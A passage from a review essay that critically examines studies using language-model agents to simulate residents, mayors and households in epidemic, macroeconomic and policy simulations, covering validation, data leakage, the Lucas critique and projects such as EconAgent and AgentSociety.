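| "is aware of" for "knows about" | −1.5 | No |
| "learns" for "knows" | −10 | Yes |
| Resident works despite having enough savings | +9 | Yes |
| 100 female names, instead of 50 male and 50 female | 0 | No |
| All residents named Jose or Maria | −2 | No |

Williams and Hosseinichimeh had predicted that "learns" would make residents more cautious, because it implies that the virus is news to them. The prompt is repeated daily and the residents have no memory, so in effect they hear of the virus for the first time every day. When 3% of the town is newly ill, using "learns" lowers the fitted share of residents going out by about a third, from about 31% to 21%.

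Contrary to Williams and Hosseinichimeh's prediction, residents with enough savings to stay at home were more likely to go to work, and the gap widened as cases rose. The researchers suggest that the language model may treat people who work without needing the money as people who enjoy working. The wording may also have contributed, because the new sentence describes the resident as going to work "even though" there are enough savings. This changes both the resident's finances and the resident's apparent commitment to the job. A modeller who used such a sentence to study emergency payments could conclude that the payments spread disease.

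Each version was run only five times, so comparing two versions means comparing five epidemics with five others. The regressions use between 316 and 383 observations, but each observation is one day of an epidemic, and days from the same run are not independent because today's cases result from last week's decisions. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

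The small number of runs also makes it hard to trust the results that showed no difference. In the 2023 study, a resident's gender had a significant effect on staying at home, although the prompt could only hint at gender through the resident's name. The later study found no effect when all the residents had female names. The first effect may have been a quirk of one large run, or five small runs may have been too few to detect it. The later study also tried only one pair of synonyms, which were very close in meaning, and Williams and Hosseinichimeh accept that more distant ones might matter.

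The general pattern held in every version, with fewer residents going out as cases rose. *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation with the same main title as the 2023 paper, ran the town with 21 configurations of newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of them, a given personality trait changed residents' caution in the same direction, but the size of the effect varied several-fold. A model's size, version or release date did not predict how its town would behave, so a modeller can't assume that the newest model is the most accurate. The dissertation concludes that the method supports qualitative claims better than the quantitative ones that modellers usually want.

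*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) likewise found that Llama-3 and Mistral agents given identical prompts differed in how often they reported being ill.

System dynamicists have also taken up the problem, as in Zewei Li and Qi Wu's 2025 article *Let it go or control it all?* in *System Dynamics Review*. Modellers do face this choice when they write prompts. If the prompt is short, the agents' behaviour depends on assumptions inside the language model that nobody can read. Longer, more precise instructions give the modeller back control, but enough of them turn the prompt into a behavioural rule written in English, which runs more slowly than a coded one.

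### A language model as mayor

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan reversed the roles, using the equation for the residents and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model from 2025, for the mayor, Jennifer. Each week the prompt gives Jennifer the latest cases, her previous decision and five remembered weeks, chosen at random with recent weeks more likely. She forecasts the next week's cases and sets business restrictions between 0 and 100%.

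A complete shutdown cuts transmission by 80%. Restrictions at 62.5% of full strength therefore halve transmission, which is enough to stop an epidemic in which each case infects two others.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested four kinds of mayor in two versions of the city, with ten runs of one year for each combination. In one version, residents respond to risk through the term b. In the other, b is always 1, so only the mayor can slow the disease. Two kinds of mayor received a paragraph explaining the feedback loops in an epidemic, and two used the average of ten separate replies from the language model. The table compares each mayor's total infections over the year with those under the basic mayor.

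| Mayor | Residents take no precautions | Residents respond to risk |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten replies | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Average of ten replies, with explanation | About half | About a third fewer |

The basic mayor mostly reacted to events, tightening restrictions after cases rose and loosening them after cases fell. The best predictor of a decision was the previous week's decision. The mayor was also more lenient when its memory included weeks with many cases, much as a person might get used to them.

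Averaging ten replies made things worse unless the prompt included the explanation. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad reply, such as a call to lift all restrictions, can distort the average. That can't account for much, since nine replies of 50% and one of zero still average 45%. Their other suggestion, that averaging reinforces the mayor's inertia, seems more likely.

The explanation helped, but Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan wrote a separate one for each city, and each correctly described how that city worked. For the city without voluntary caution, they even told the model that people ignore the disease unless the government acts. The experiment shows that a language model can use a correct theory, but real mayors receive conflicting and sometimes wrong advice, as Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge.

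The scoring also favours strict mayors. Jennifer is prompted to balance health against the economy and to keep the city open by default, but Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan judge her by infections and forecasting errors and do not count the cost of closed businesses. They argue that the informed mayor did well in the second city by acting sooner, without necessarily restricting more. However, in their regression for that city, the explanation raised restrictions by about three percentage points for the same recent cases and past decisions.

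They call the mayor's behaviour human-like, but they compared the four mayors only with one another. Comparing the mayors' decisions with those of real officials would test that description. Comparing them with a simple written rule, such as closing half of all businesses when daily cases exceed 1,000, would show whether the city needs a language model.

The model leaves out elections, courts, lobbying and public anger, so residents can influence their mayor only through how many of them fall ill. This simplification is reasonable in a study of epidemic control, but a study of how people lose influence over a government run by AI would have to include those things, because they are the means of influence people could lose.

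*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* is also in the proceedings of the 2026 system dynamics conference, so researchers in the field are at least considering the approach.

### Salt Lake County

Models of imaginary towns cannot be checked against real case counts. *LLM-powered reasoning in agent-based modeling* (Moon, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) uses HALE (Hybrid Agent-based and Language-driven Epidemic) to simulate Salt Lake County, Utah, from September 2020 to February 2022. Most of the researchers work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

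HALE starts from an agent-based model that uses data on people's activities, such as school, office work and shopping, and where they do them. Such data are hard to collect, and they soon go out of date because people change their habits during an epidemic. The language model predicts these changes, and the program updates who meets whom.

Moon and colleagues report that HALE came closer to the observed peak and size of the epidemic than the agent-based model alone, which tended to overestimate both. This is better evidence than a resemblance to pandemics in general, but the agent-based model alone is easy to improve on. A model whose residents keep their old habits during a pandemic will predict too many infections, and almost any mechanism that keeps them home would reduce the number. The Virginia Tech group's one-line term b might have had the same effect. HALE would have to outperform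 the same agent-based model with that term added to show that the language model itself is useful.

Leakage is also a problem, because the test period ended in early 2022 and recent language models were trained on plenty of text about it. A model that predicts caution in the winter of 2020–21 may be reproducing accounts from its training data of how cautious people were then.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. For each week of the epidemic, the prompt contains a real participant's age and diary and the current rules on workplaces and staying at home, and the language model answers with what the participant would keep doing. When the system reconstructs the past, the prompt also includes that week's actual cases and deaths. When it forecasts, the prompt includes hospital admissions only up to the previous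 week, and the system uses its own predictions for later weeks.

Withholding the later figures keeps them out of the prompt but does not remove them from the language model's training text, since the diaries cover weeks in 2020 and 2021. Avoiding this problem would require a test on an outbreak that began after training ended.

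## Simulated households and the macroeconomy

The effect of a tax or an interest rate depends on how millions of households respond to it, so macroeconomists, like epidemic modellers, need response curves. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) got them from the language model GPT-3.5, which made the decisions for 100 households in a small artificial economy over 240 simulated months. That model is now old, so the results are out of date, but later projects reused the design and the tests.

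### One month for Adam Mills

One of the households is Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York. According to his prompt for February 2001, he will earn $84,144.58 that month if he works, slightly less than before "due to the deflation of the labor market". The prompt also lists his spending and tax from the previous month, the tax brackets, the price of essential goods ($135.82), his savings ($12,456.42) and the interest rate (3%). The program includes the previous month's exchange as a memory, and once a quarter it prompts the model to reflect on the labour, consumption and financial markets.

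The language model then returns Adam's willingness to work and the share of his savings and income that he plans to spend, each as a number between 0 and 1.

Ordinary code does the rest, treating the willingness to work as a probability and drawing a random number to decide whether Adam works. Suppose he does, and his spending share is 0.5. He pays $28,216 in tax under the 2018 US brackets, and the government divides all tax revenue equally among the households, much like the basic incomes that later simulations tested. If his share of the revenue is still $6,351, he has $74,736 including his savings and plans to spend $37,368, enough for 275 units of goods.

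Every worker, whether an athlete or a dog walker, produces 168 units a month. Suppose 90 households work and produce 15,120 units, nothing is left over from earlier months, and the households want to buy 16,800. The code calculates the imbalance as

φ = (demand − supply) / (the larger of the two) = 1,680 / 16,800 = 0.1

Prices then rise by a random amount of up to 10% of φ (1% here), and wages by up to 5% of φ (0.5%). If there were a surplus, both would fall.

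Once a year the bank sets the interest rate with a version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula for central banks:

r = 1% + 2% + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − unemployment), but never below zero

With inflation at 2% and unemployment at 4%, the rate is 3%. If unemployment rises to 8%, the rate falls to 1%.

The language model thus supplies 200 numbers a month, and the modellers wrote everything else. They left out firms, so nobody hires or fires anyone. An unemployed household is one that did not work that month, although its next prompt includes the statement that it "became unemployed".

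### Two textbook patterns

Li and colleagues compared these households with households that followed written rules from two earlier economic models, households that followed a mixture of the two, and households that had learned by trial and error to maximise their own satisfaction. With the language model, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, and unemployment was mostly between 2% and 12%. With the written rules, inflation sometimes exceeded 20%, and the trial-and-error households had about 46% unemployment.

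Li and colleagues had to write a substitute for the earlier models' rules for work, which depend on firms. The versions they tested are therefore not quite the original models, and a bad result from them may be due to the substitute.

They also checked for two patterns found in real economic data. The Phillips curve is the tendency for wages and prices to rise faster when unemployment is low, because employers then have to compete for workers. Okun's law is the tendency for output to grow more slowly, or shrink, when unemployment rises. EconAgent reproduced both, with correlations of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law, where −1 means that two quantities move in exactly opposite directions. Li and colleagues report that none of the rival households reproduced both.

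Okun's law appears in this simulation however the households decide whether to work, so it can't be used to judge their decisions. A year has 1,200 household-months, and each month worked adds 168 units to output. At 5% unemployment the households work 1,140 months, and at 10% they work 1,080, so output is 5.3% lower. When Itkin replaced the work decision with a coin toss, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than with the language model.

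The Phillips curve is a better test because the equations alone tend to produce the opposite relationship. When a household stops working, the economy loses 168 units of goods. If everyone keeps spending as before, goods run short and wages rise, so high unemployment comes with high inflation. The rule-based households produced this reversed curve. To produce the usual curve, households must cut their spending by enough to outweigh the lost production. The language model's households did plan to spend a significantly smaller share of their money in the years of highest unemployment than in the years of lowest unemployment.

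That caution came from the language model, but it could reflect either how households behave or how economics textbooks describe them. The prompts make the textbook explanation hard to dismiss. Li and colleagues included economic keywords so that the model would apply economic principles, and one household attributed its smaller budget to "the continued deflation in the labor market", a phrase few people would use about their own shopping. When the researchers removed the module that supplies the persona and the economic cues, unemployment and inflation became unrealistically steady, but removing both at once makes it impossible to tell which mattered. A more useful experiment would keep Adam's figures, delete words such as "deflation", and test whether he still saved more in bad times.

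Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that recall is not necessarily a fault. They compare an economics student who has memorised the answer to a famous problem with one who has memorised the general principle and can apply it to new problems. A language model that behaves like the second student could be useful if the principle is right. I think this is a good defence of using such models to explore theories, but it weakens the Phillips curve as evidence. If the model has learned the theory, reproducing the theory's prediction doesn't show that real households follow it.

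The size of the correlation is not informative either. Itkin fitted a rule with twelve parameters to households whose choices follow the economic cycle, which gave a Phillips correlation of −0.569, close to EconAgent's. The correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because averaging over more households removes noise. A modeller could therefore strengthen the correlation by adding households, without making any of them more realistic.

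Li and colleagues also simulated a shock by adding a sentence about the COVID-19 outbreak and the national emergency to every prompt from March 2020 onward. Unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, but this may be leakage, as in Dewberry Hollow. The mechanism was also wrong, because in 2020 employers laid people off, whereas EconAgent's households became less willing to work.

Later projects also judged their results against textbook economics. *SimCity* (2025) used the same two regularities as major tests of its simulated economy, but notes that the real Phillips curve is shallow and has flattened in recent decades, so a steeper simulated curve isn't necessarily better. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language-model agent set taxes for up to 100 simulated workers, and its tax schedules were close to optimal according to economic theory. *Shachi* (2025) ran EconAgent's economy with different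 language models and found that the economy behaved differently depending on the model.

### AI and the wage gap

More recently, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to study whether AI will widen the gap between high and low earners. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, they created 1,000 workers to match Chinese statistics on age, occupation and pay. Each worker has a routine, manual, cognitive or managerial job with low, medium or high exposure to AI. Every simulated year, a language model, GLM-4-Flash, chooses one of four words for each employed worker: Resist (stay put), Migrate (change occupation), Upgrade (learn AI skills) or Exit. Unemployed workers either look for a job or don't.

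The prompts turn numbers into a story, and the modellers choose the worker's mood as well as the circumstances. A worker with medium exposure, for example, is told that some colleagues' positions "have been optimized away" and that "You're worried but not yet panicking".

Written rules then set the consequences. A successful upgrade raises pay by 21%, and a failed one costs an employed worker 5% of a year's pay. Workers in highly exposed jobs have a 54% chance each year of migrating or exiting, and those who stay take a 25% pay cut.

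Over five years the average wage of the top tenth of earners rose from 5.27 to 7.66 times that of the bottom tenth. The number of workers in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1, which Hu and colleagues present as a sign of the language model's flexibility. But the 54% rule alone would produce almost the same fall. If 46% of the workers stay each year and nobody joins them, about four of the 180 are left after five years.

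In the most informative check, Hu and colleagues ran 30 repeated simulations in which they switched the AI shocks on and off and replaced the language model's choices with random ones. The table shows the average ratio after five years.

| Who chooses | AI shocks on | AI shocks off |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Chance | 5.68 | 5.77 |

When the language model makes the choices, AI adds about 0.9 to the ratio. But the ratio also climbs well above 5.27 without AI shocks, and that rise accounts for more than half of the total increase. When the choices are random, AI makes no clear difference. So the language model matters here, though it did not for the waves in Dewberry Hollow. The headline result therefore depends on whether Chinese workers would choose as GLM-4-Flash does, which nobody has checked.

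Much of the widening probably comes from the reward for upgrading. In the main run, the 1,000 workers completed 1,673 upgrades, which means many of them received the 21% rise more than once. Five upgrades would multiply a worker's pay by 2.6. The 21% comes from research showing that people with AI skills earn about that much more than average, which is a single gap, not a rise that someone can receive every year.

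Hu and colleagues varied the size of this reward, and the ratio stayed above 5.27 even when an upgrade brought no extra pay. This is a weak test, since random choices without AI also give a ratio above 5.27. The gap also widened with all three of the other language models they tried, but the final ratio reached 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. Changing the language model can therefore move the result more than twice as much as switching AI on.

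The policy experiment offered RMB 3,000 for AI training to anyone earning less than RMB 80,000 a year. Between 93% and 97% of eligible workers took part each year. From the third year, the ratio of top to bottom earnings was lower than without the subsidy, but the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality across the whole population, did not clearly improve.

| Over five years | No subsidy | Subsidy |
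|---|---|---|
| Attempts to upgrade | 3,289 | 3,836 |
| Successful upgrades | 1,673 | 1,807 |
| Success rate | 50.9% | 47.1% |

The subsidy brought 547 more attempts but only 134 more successes, because it drew in workers whom the modellers had set to learn more slowly. An employed worker who earns RMB 70,000 and fails loses RMB 3,500, which is more than the subsidy. The simulation has no firms or vacancies, so it can't show whether employers would want the newly trained workers. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about mechanisms, not as forecasts of wages in China.

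### Twelve million households

The largest of these projects comes from the University of Hong Kong. For *S²-MAS*, Yang Li, Di Wan and colleagues (2026) built 500 million synthetic household personas from survey data, each with 36 attributes such as income, debt and education, and used 12 million of them in their main experiment. Each household made one choice under each of two conditions, and a ledger then tracked its money for 12 months. A separate 24-month simulation, in which earlier repayments affected later loan offers, had only 10,000 households.

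Yang Li and colleagues needed 24 million simulated choices, and prompting a large chatbot for each one would have been slow and expensive. They instead used YN-mini, a small model that picks from a list of options and writes no text, and trained it on 2.9 million survey answers. It made all the choices in about four hours.

The experiment offered each household a purchase of CNY 20,000 and then one of CNY 30,000, with a matching credit limit. The household could postpone the purchase, or borrow to pay for half or all of it. The larger offer raised average spending over the year by CNY 2,887 and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. Households headed by someone aged 25 to 34 spent an extra CNY 9,162. All 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over refused both offers.

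No real population is that uniform, and simulating millions of households doesn't correct an error they all share. Yang Li and colleagues say the age pattern needs to be checked against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasts.

The main experiment used English prompts, but the prompt language may matter even more than age. In a smaller test based on 207 records, making the purchase and the credit limit 50% larger raised spending by CNY 17,148 with English prompts and by CNY 1,194 with Chinese ones.

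Unlike EconAgent, this project compared its model with real people's answers. YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6% of the survey answers that the researchers had held back, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. Accuracy fell to 69.6% when the researchers gave the model another respondent's details, so the persona helped. On part of the test, YN-mini scored 74.7% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, but the gap was much smaller on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

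Yang Li and colleagues also tried to predict what 1,060 real urban households spent in 2018, when China cut income tax starting in October. Two-thirds of each forecast came from the household's earlier rate of spending, and the simulation supplied the last four months. They tested YN-mini and two larger models alongside a "rational" household that solves the saving problem mathematically. The last column compares simulations with and without the tax cut, which was worth CNY 221 per household over those four months.

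| Source of forecast | Typical error (CNY) | Average predicted spending (actual: 99,301) | Effect of tax cut on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier spending, unchanged | 52,421 | – | – |
| Rational household | 53,128 | 92,840 | +250 |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 53,990 | 90,544 | +503 |
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 51,312 | 79,746 | −904 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | 116,041 | −2,006 |

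The best forecast was only 2% more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed. In the model that produced it, households also responded to a tax cut by spending CNY 904 less. The list of options may explain part of this response, because it only let households change their spending in steps of about 3% of their available money. For a household with CNY 40,000, one step is CNY 1,250, far more than the tax cut. But the rational household chose from the same list and still responded sensibly.

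### The Lucas critique

A model can forecast spending fairly well and still be useless for predicting the effect of a policy. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that governments then used. Such models estimate how people behaved in the past, but behaviour depends on what people expect, and a new policy can change their expectations. The estimates may then stop holding just when the government relies on them.

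Lucas's example of household spending shows how this happens. Suppose people spend 90% of any income they expect to last, and that in the past half of the variation in income was lasting and half was temporary. An economist who compares spending with income will find that people spend about 45 cents of each extra dollar. That estimate works well for forecasting as long as income keeps varying in the same way. Now the government changes taxes:

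| Policy | Prediction from past data | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 once | $450 more spending | About $45 |
| $1,000 every year | $450 more spending a year | $900 a year |

The $45 assumes that people treat a single payment of $1,000 as worth $50 a year for life, and spend 90% of that.

The critique applies directly to the Phillips curve, one of Lucas's main targets. Forecasting models had implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas agreed with theorists who held that this trade-off would disappear in the long run. EconAgent's tax brackets and interest-rate formula stay the same throughout the 20-year simulation, so its Phillips curve doesn't show what would happen if a government tried to exploit the trade-off.

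Horton and colleagues argue that language-model agents are less exposed to the critique because they can reason about a change instead of following a fixed rule. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) makes a similar case for using such agents to simulate pandemic policies. The argument has some force, because an equation with a coefficient of 0.45 treats a single payment the same as a permanent tax cut, whereas a language model can read a description of the policy and distinguish the two.

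But the prompt has to include that information. Adam Mills receives this month's tax brackets but not how long they will last, so he could not respond correctly to a temporary tax cut even if he reasoned perfectly. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) explains that when people look ahead, their choices depend on the whole future policy they expect. A modeller therefore has to work out their decisions again under the new rule, because a model that has learned only from behaviour under the old one will be biased.

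A language model learns from text that people wrote under old rules, so its predictions of how people will respond to a new rule may be out of date. The Chinese tax cut is a small example. The cut was permanent and the simulated households received the resulting path of their income, but the three models still gave conflicting predictions about whether spending would rise or fall. The data don't include a clean measure of how real households responded, so we can't tell which model was closest.

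*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested four general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The models answered questions about the policies without simulating households. They were right 79.6% of the time overall but had serious failures on counterintuitive results. If simulated households share this weakness, they will be least reliable on counterintuitive findings like Forrester's.

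## AgentSociety's tests of basic income and other policies

The simulations of epidemics and household budgets each cover one part of life. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to cover most of it at once in *AgentSociety*, where simulated residents commute, work, shop, argue and message their friends in the same city. They built the simulator at Tsinghua University in Beijing and published the study in the journal *iFuture* in July 2026.

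The AgentSociety paper offers the simulator to social scientists and governments as a cheap way to try out policies, and reports that it reproduced what happened in five real-world cases. By contrast, one basic income experiment in Kenya has taken more than 12 years and cost $30 million, according to a companion paper by the same group, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments*.

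### A day in the simulated city

Each agent has a fixed profile (name, age, gender, education and personality) and a status made up of things that change, such as its savings and friendships. Six numbers from 0 to 10 represent its emotions (sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise), and the language model revises them after each event. Its attitude to a topic such as gun control is also a number from 0 to 10.

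The agent's needs determine what it does next. The program keeps a score between 0 and 1 for how well each need is met: food, rest, safety (which includes earning a living) and company. It ranks these needs following the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who argued that people generally see to basic needs first. When hunger becomes urgent at 12:30, for example, the agent stops its office work, and the language model writes a plan to go to the grocery store, compare prices, make lunch and eat. The program then stores what happened in one stream of memories and the agent's reaction in another, and the language model updates the scores.

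For a trip, the language model chooses only the type of place and how far the agent will travel. A formula known as the gravity model picks the place itself:

P_j = (S_j / D_j^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_k^β)

P_j is the probability of going to place j, S_j is how attractive the place is, D_j is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance deters people. The sum runs over all the places the agent could choose. Suppose two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away, and β is 2. The farther café has a quarter of the nearer one's weight, so the probability that the agent goes to the nearer one is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%.

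Ordinary code runs the agents' surroundings. The city uses real road maps and has cars, buses and taxis. A social network links agents to family, friends and colleagues, and can block messages or users as a platform's moderators would. The economy follows EconAgent's design and adds firms, but has no unemployment or wage bargaining.

The engine runs the agents independently, so none has to wait its turn, and passes their messages through software designed for networks of sensors and household devices. On one large server, a round of activity for 10,000 agents took less than eight minutes, and the language model was the main bottleneck.

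The study's headline figures are 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. An agent averages 492 interactions per simulated day, so 10,000 agents reach nearly 5 million in one day. About 466 of those 492 are requests for data from the city's map and traffic software, and nine are messages to other agents. The policy experiments used far fewer than 10,000 agents. The three covered in the companion paper used 100 each.

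As a general check on realism, Piao and colleagues had 35 people rate the plausibility of the agents' behaviour over a typical day. The behaviour scored 6.65 out of 10, compared with 4.71 when the agents' needs were switched off. These ratings measure face validity, and the agents' schedules are more plausible than their thoughts. In the published example, the agent goes to bed thinking that "Resource allocation efficiency impacts systemic stability".

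### A thousand dollars a month

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. To test it, Piao and colleagues created agents to match the population of places in Texas where people had received such payments. They ran the economy twice, once with every agent receiving $1,000 a month from step 96 onwards and once without the payments, and compared the two runs over the 24 steps after the payments began.

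The companion paper describes the experiment as covering ten years, or 120 months, so each step is apparently a month, with eight years for the economy to settle and then two years of payments.

When agents received the payments, they spent more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues plot both results but describe only their direction. They say this direction matches a real trial and validates the simulation's realism.

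In that trial, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. Its organisers have published the results in several papers.

| | Simulation | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who received $1,000 a month | Every agent | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 |
| Comparison | The same economy without payments | 2,000 similar adults who received $50 a month |
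| Length of payments | Apparently two years | Three years |
| Spending | Rose | Rose by at least $300 a month |
| Mental health | Depression fell | Improved in the first year only |
| Work | Not reported | Fell somewhat |

The simulation's design made a rise in spending almost certain. Each month, the language model returns the share of an agent's savings and income to spend. An agent with $5,000 that spends 40% of it spends $2,000. With another $1,000, the same share comes to $2,400. Spending would fall only if the agent cut its share below a third.

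Comparing amounts would have been a better test, and the trial provides them. OpenResearch's summary, *Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, gives the $300 figure and notes that spending rose most on housing, food and cars. The full paper, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), adjusts for underreporting and estimates that people spent 38 to 50 cents of each extra dollar on goods that are soon used up and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting ones. Simulated figures far outside those ranges would have counted against the model.

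The simulated effect on depression could have gone either way, and its match with the trial is doubtful. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in stress and psychological distress in the trial's first year, but no significant difference between the groups by the second. Over the whole trial, they can rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations, a tiny effect. A simulation that matched the trial would therefore show depression falling and then returning to the comparison group's level. Piao and colleagues report a reduction but do not mention that it faded.

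The trial's first year fell during the pandemic and might not be typical, so that year's improvement is a poor benchmark for a simulation set in no particular year.

A simulator would be worth having if it could predict results like this fading, where the long-run effect differs from the short-run one. The trial's health findings were hard to predict. Experts surveyed by the researchers were too optimistic about self-reported health, exercise and the use of medical care. A language model trained on the experts' writing might well share that optimism.

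The effect on work is the most disputed part of the basic income debate. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked somewhat less. AgentSociety produces a willingness to work for every agent every month, so Piao and colleagues could have compared it with and without basic income, but they report no result for this.

The simulation might be more useful for studying how payments to everybody could affect prices and wages. The trial could not answer that question, because a thousand recipients among millions of people are too few to affect either. But agreement with the trial is little evidence that AgentSociety gets those wider effects right.

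Its interviews suggest that it may not. In the companion paper, one agent, Ruth Anderson, mentions earning $3.90 an hour, and several others worry that negative interest rates are shrinking their savings. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25, and the Federal Reserve has never set a negative rate. Over its ten years, the simulated economy had apparently become very different from that of Texas. Piao and colleagues nevertheless list protection from negative interest rates among the agents' recommendations for improving basic income. This is one of the few findings they could not have taken from the published literature on the trial, and it probably comes from the simulator's formulas for wages and interest.

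### A hurricane, two kinds of argument and a green campaign

The other four experiments used different standards of agreement with reality.

| Experiment | Agents | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | 1,000 (100 in the companion paper) | Daily trips resembled phone-based records of visits |
| Polarization over gun control | 100 | Results fitted one side of a debate among researchers |
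| Inflammatory messages | Hundreds | Emotional messages spread further, as in earlier studies |
| Green travel in Beijing | 200 | Appeals to personal morality worked best, as in earlier studies |

Only the hurricane experiment included a numerical comparison with real data. The agents lived in Columbia, South Carolina, and the program changed the weather in their prompts. The share of people travelling fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30%, then recovered. The simulated daily pattern differed from the real one by 12.73% on average.

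The direction of the change was hardly in doubt, because the prompt that sets how far an agent will travel includes the weather and the agent's mood, and states that a better mood generally means a greater willingness to travel. To check whether the real result had leaked into the language model's training data, Piao and colleagues prompted the model for the actual percentage fall in visits, and it could not supply one. The model had probably not memorised the figure, but it could predict a fall without it, because its training text contains plenty about people staying at home in storms.

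The dates are a bigger problem. The experiment puts the hurricane's landfall between 31 August and 2 September, when Dorian was still over or near the Bahamas. Dorian did not pass the South Carolina coast until 5 September, by which time the experiment treated it as over and real visits had recovered. The Labor Day weekend, when many people don't go to work, also fell on 31 August to 2 September. The holiday probably caused at least part of the real drop, whereas the simulated drop came from telling agents that a hurricane had arrived.

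In the polarization experiment, agents began with moderate opinions on gun control (3 or 7 on the scale). When they talked freely with friends, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. When they received only messages they agreed with, 52% became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides.

Piao and colleagues present this as evidence that echo chambers polarize people and that exposure to opposing views reduces polarization. They also classify both claims as unresolved debates, so the opposite results would have agreed with published research too. They cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views could increase polarization, and a 2023 Facebook experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in which like-minded sources were not polarizing. Every agent who heard opposing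 arguments gave way, which is also suspicious because people who argue about gun control are usually more stubborn. A likely explanation is the excessive agreeableness found in Smallville.

The experiment on inflammatory messages drew on the case of a woman kept in chains in Xuzhou, which caused an outcry in China. Emotionally charged messages spread further than neutral ones. Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared them worked better than cutting the connections that carried them. The set-up alone makes this ranking plausible, because a suspension removes all of an account's connections at once, but the ranking could reverse if the platform acted only after many offences. Piao and colleagues did not compare the simulated spread with records of the real one.

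In the Beijing experiment, six invited research teams had one simulated day to persuade agents to travel in greener ways, using conversations, posters and city-wide announcements. The next day, all six groups of agents gave greener answers to a survey and produced less carbon dioxide from travel. The team that appealed most to the agents' sense of personal moral obligation did best.

Some of these messages could have failed, so the ranking of the teams is a real result. However, it rests on six cases, and no residents of Beijing received the same messages. Piao and colleagues also argue that the change in attitudes changed behaviour, because the teams with the largest gains in the survey also had the largest cuts in emissions. But two of the ten survey questions were about how the agent would travel, and the greenest answer was always listed first. A language model that had just read a day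 of green messages may have kept producing green text, first in its survey answers and then in its travel plans.

None of the five experiments produced a counterintuitive result that data supported. Their main conclusions were already in the published literature, and reproducing known findings is a sensible first test of a new instrument. Piao and colleagues suggest that such simulators could later show how unemployment changes as companies adopt AI, or what would happen if AI systems became legislators. Both questions are closely related to gradual disempowerment, but the present version could not answer the first because its agents cannot lose their jobs.

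### One answer for 21,000 people

AgentSociety's designers emphasise its size, as do the builders of even larger simulations. Chopra (2025) argues in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025* that a simulation's size often matters more than how sophisticated each agent is. His group at MIT has worked with a New Zealand research institute on a model of the country's 5 million people, and the group says this model is helping the authorities prepare for bird flu.

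*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* avoids a separate prompt for each person by grouping similar people into "archetypes". In its simulation of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, people of the same age group, sex, income group and area share an archetype. The program asks GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each archetype will go to work that week. If two of three answers are yes, each member of the group independently has a two-thirds chance of going to work. About 400 prompts are enough for one weekly decision by 8.4 million people.

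Simulated willingness to work moved in the same direction as official employment data in three of the city's five boroughs. The researchers also compared archetypes with two alternatives. They fitted all three models to past data, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80 weeks.

| Source of decisions | People simulated | Mean squared error, unemployment | Mean squared error, infections |
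|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
| Written rules | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| A separate prompt for each person | 300 | 57 | 4,312 |

The last row supports Chopra's point, since 300 people are too few to represent an epidemic in New York. The middle row is less informative because, as in the Salt Lake County comparison, the people who follow written rules never decide to stay at home.

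Sharing answers also introduces error. With three answers per archetype, the estimated probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If half of the model's answers would be yes over many prompts, three prompts can't produce that figure, and everyone in the group receives the same wrong probability. Raising the number of prompts per archetype improved the results with GPT-3.5, but adding more New Yorkers to each archetype would not have helped.

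### A billion agents

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used a larger system, Light Society, to study how opinions spread about statements such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment".

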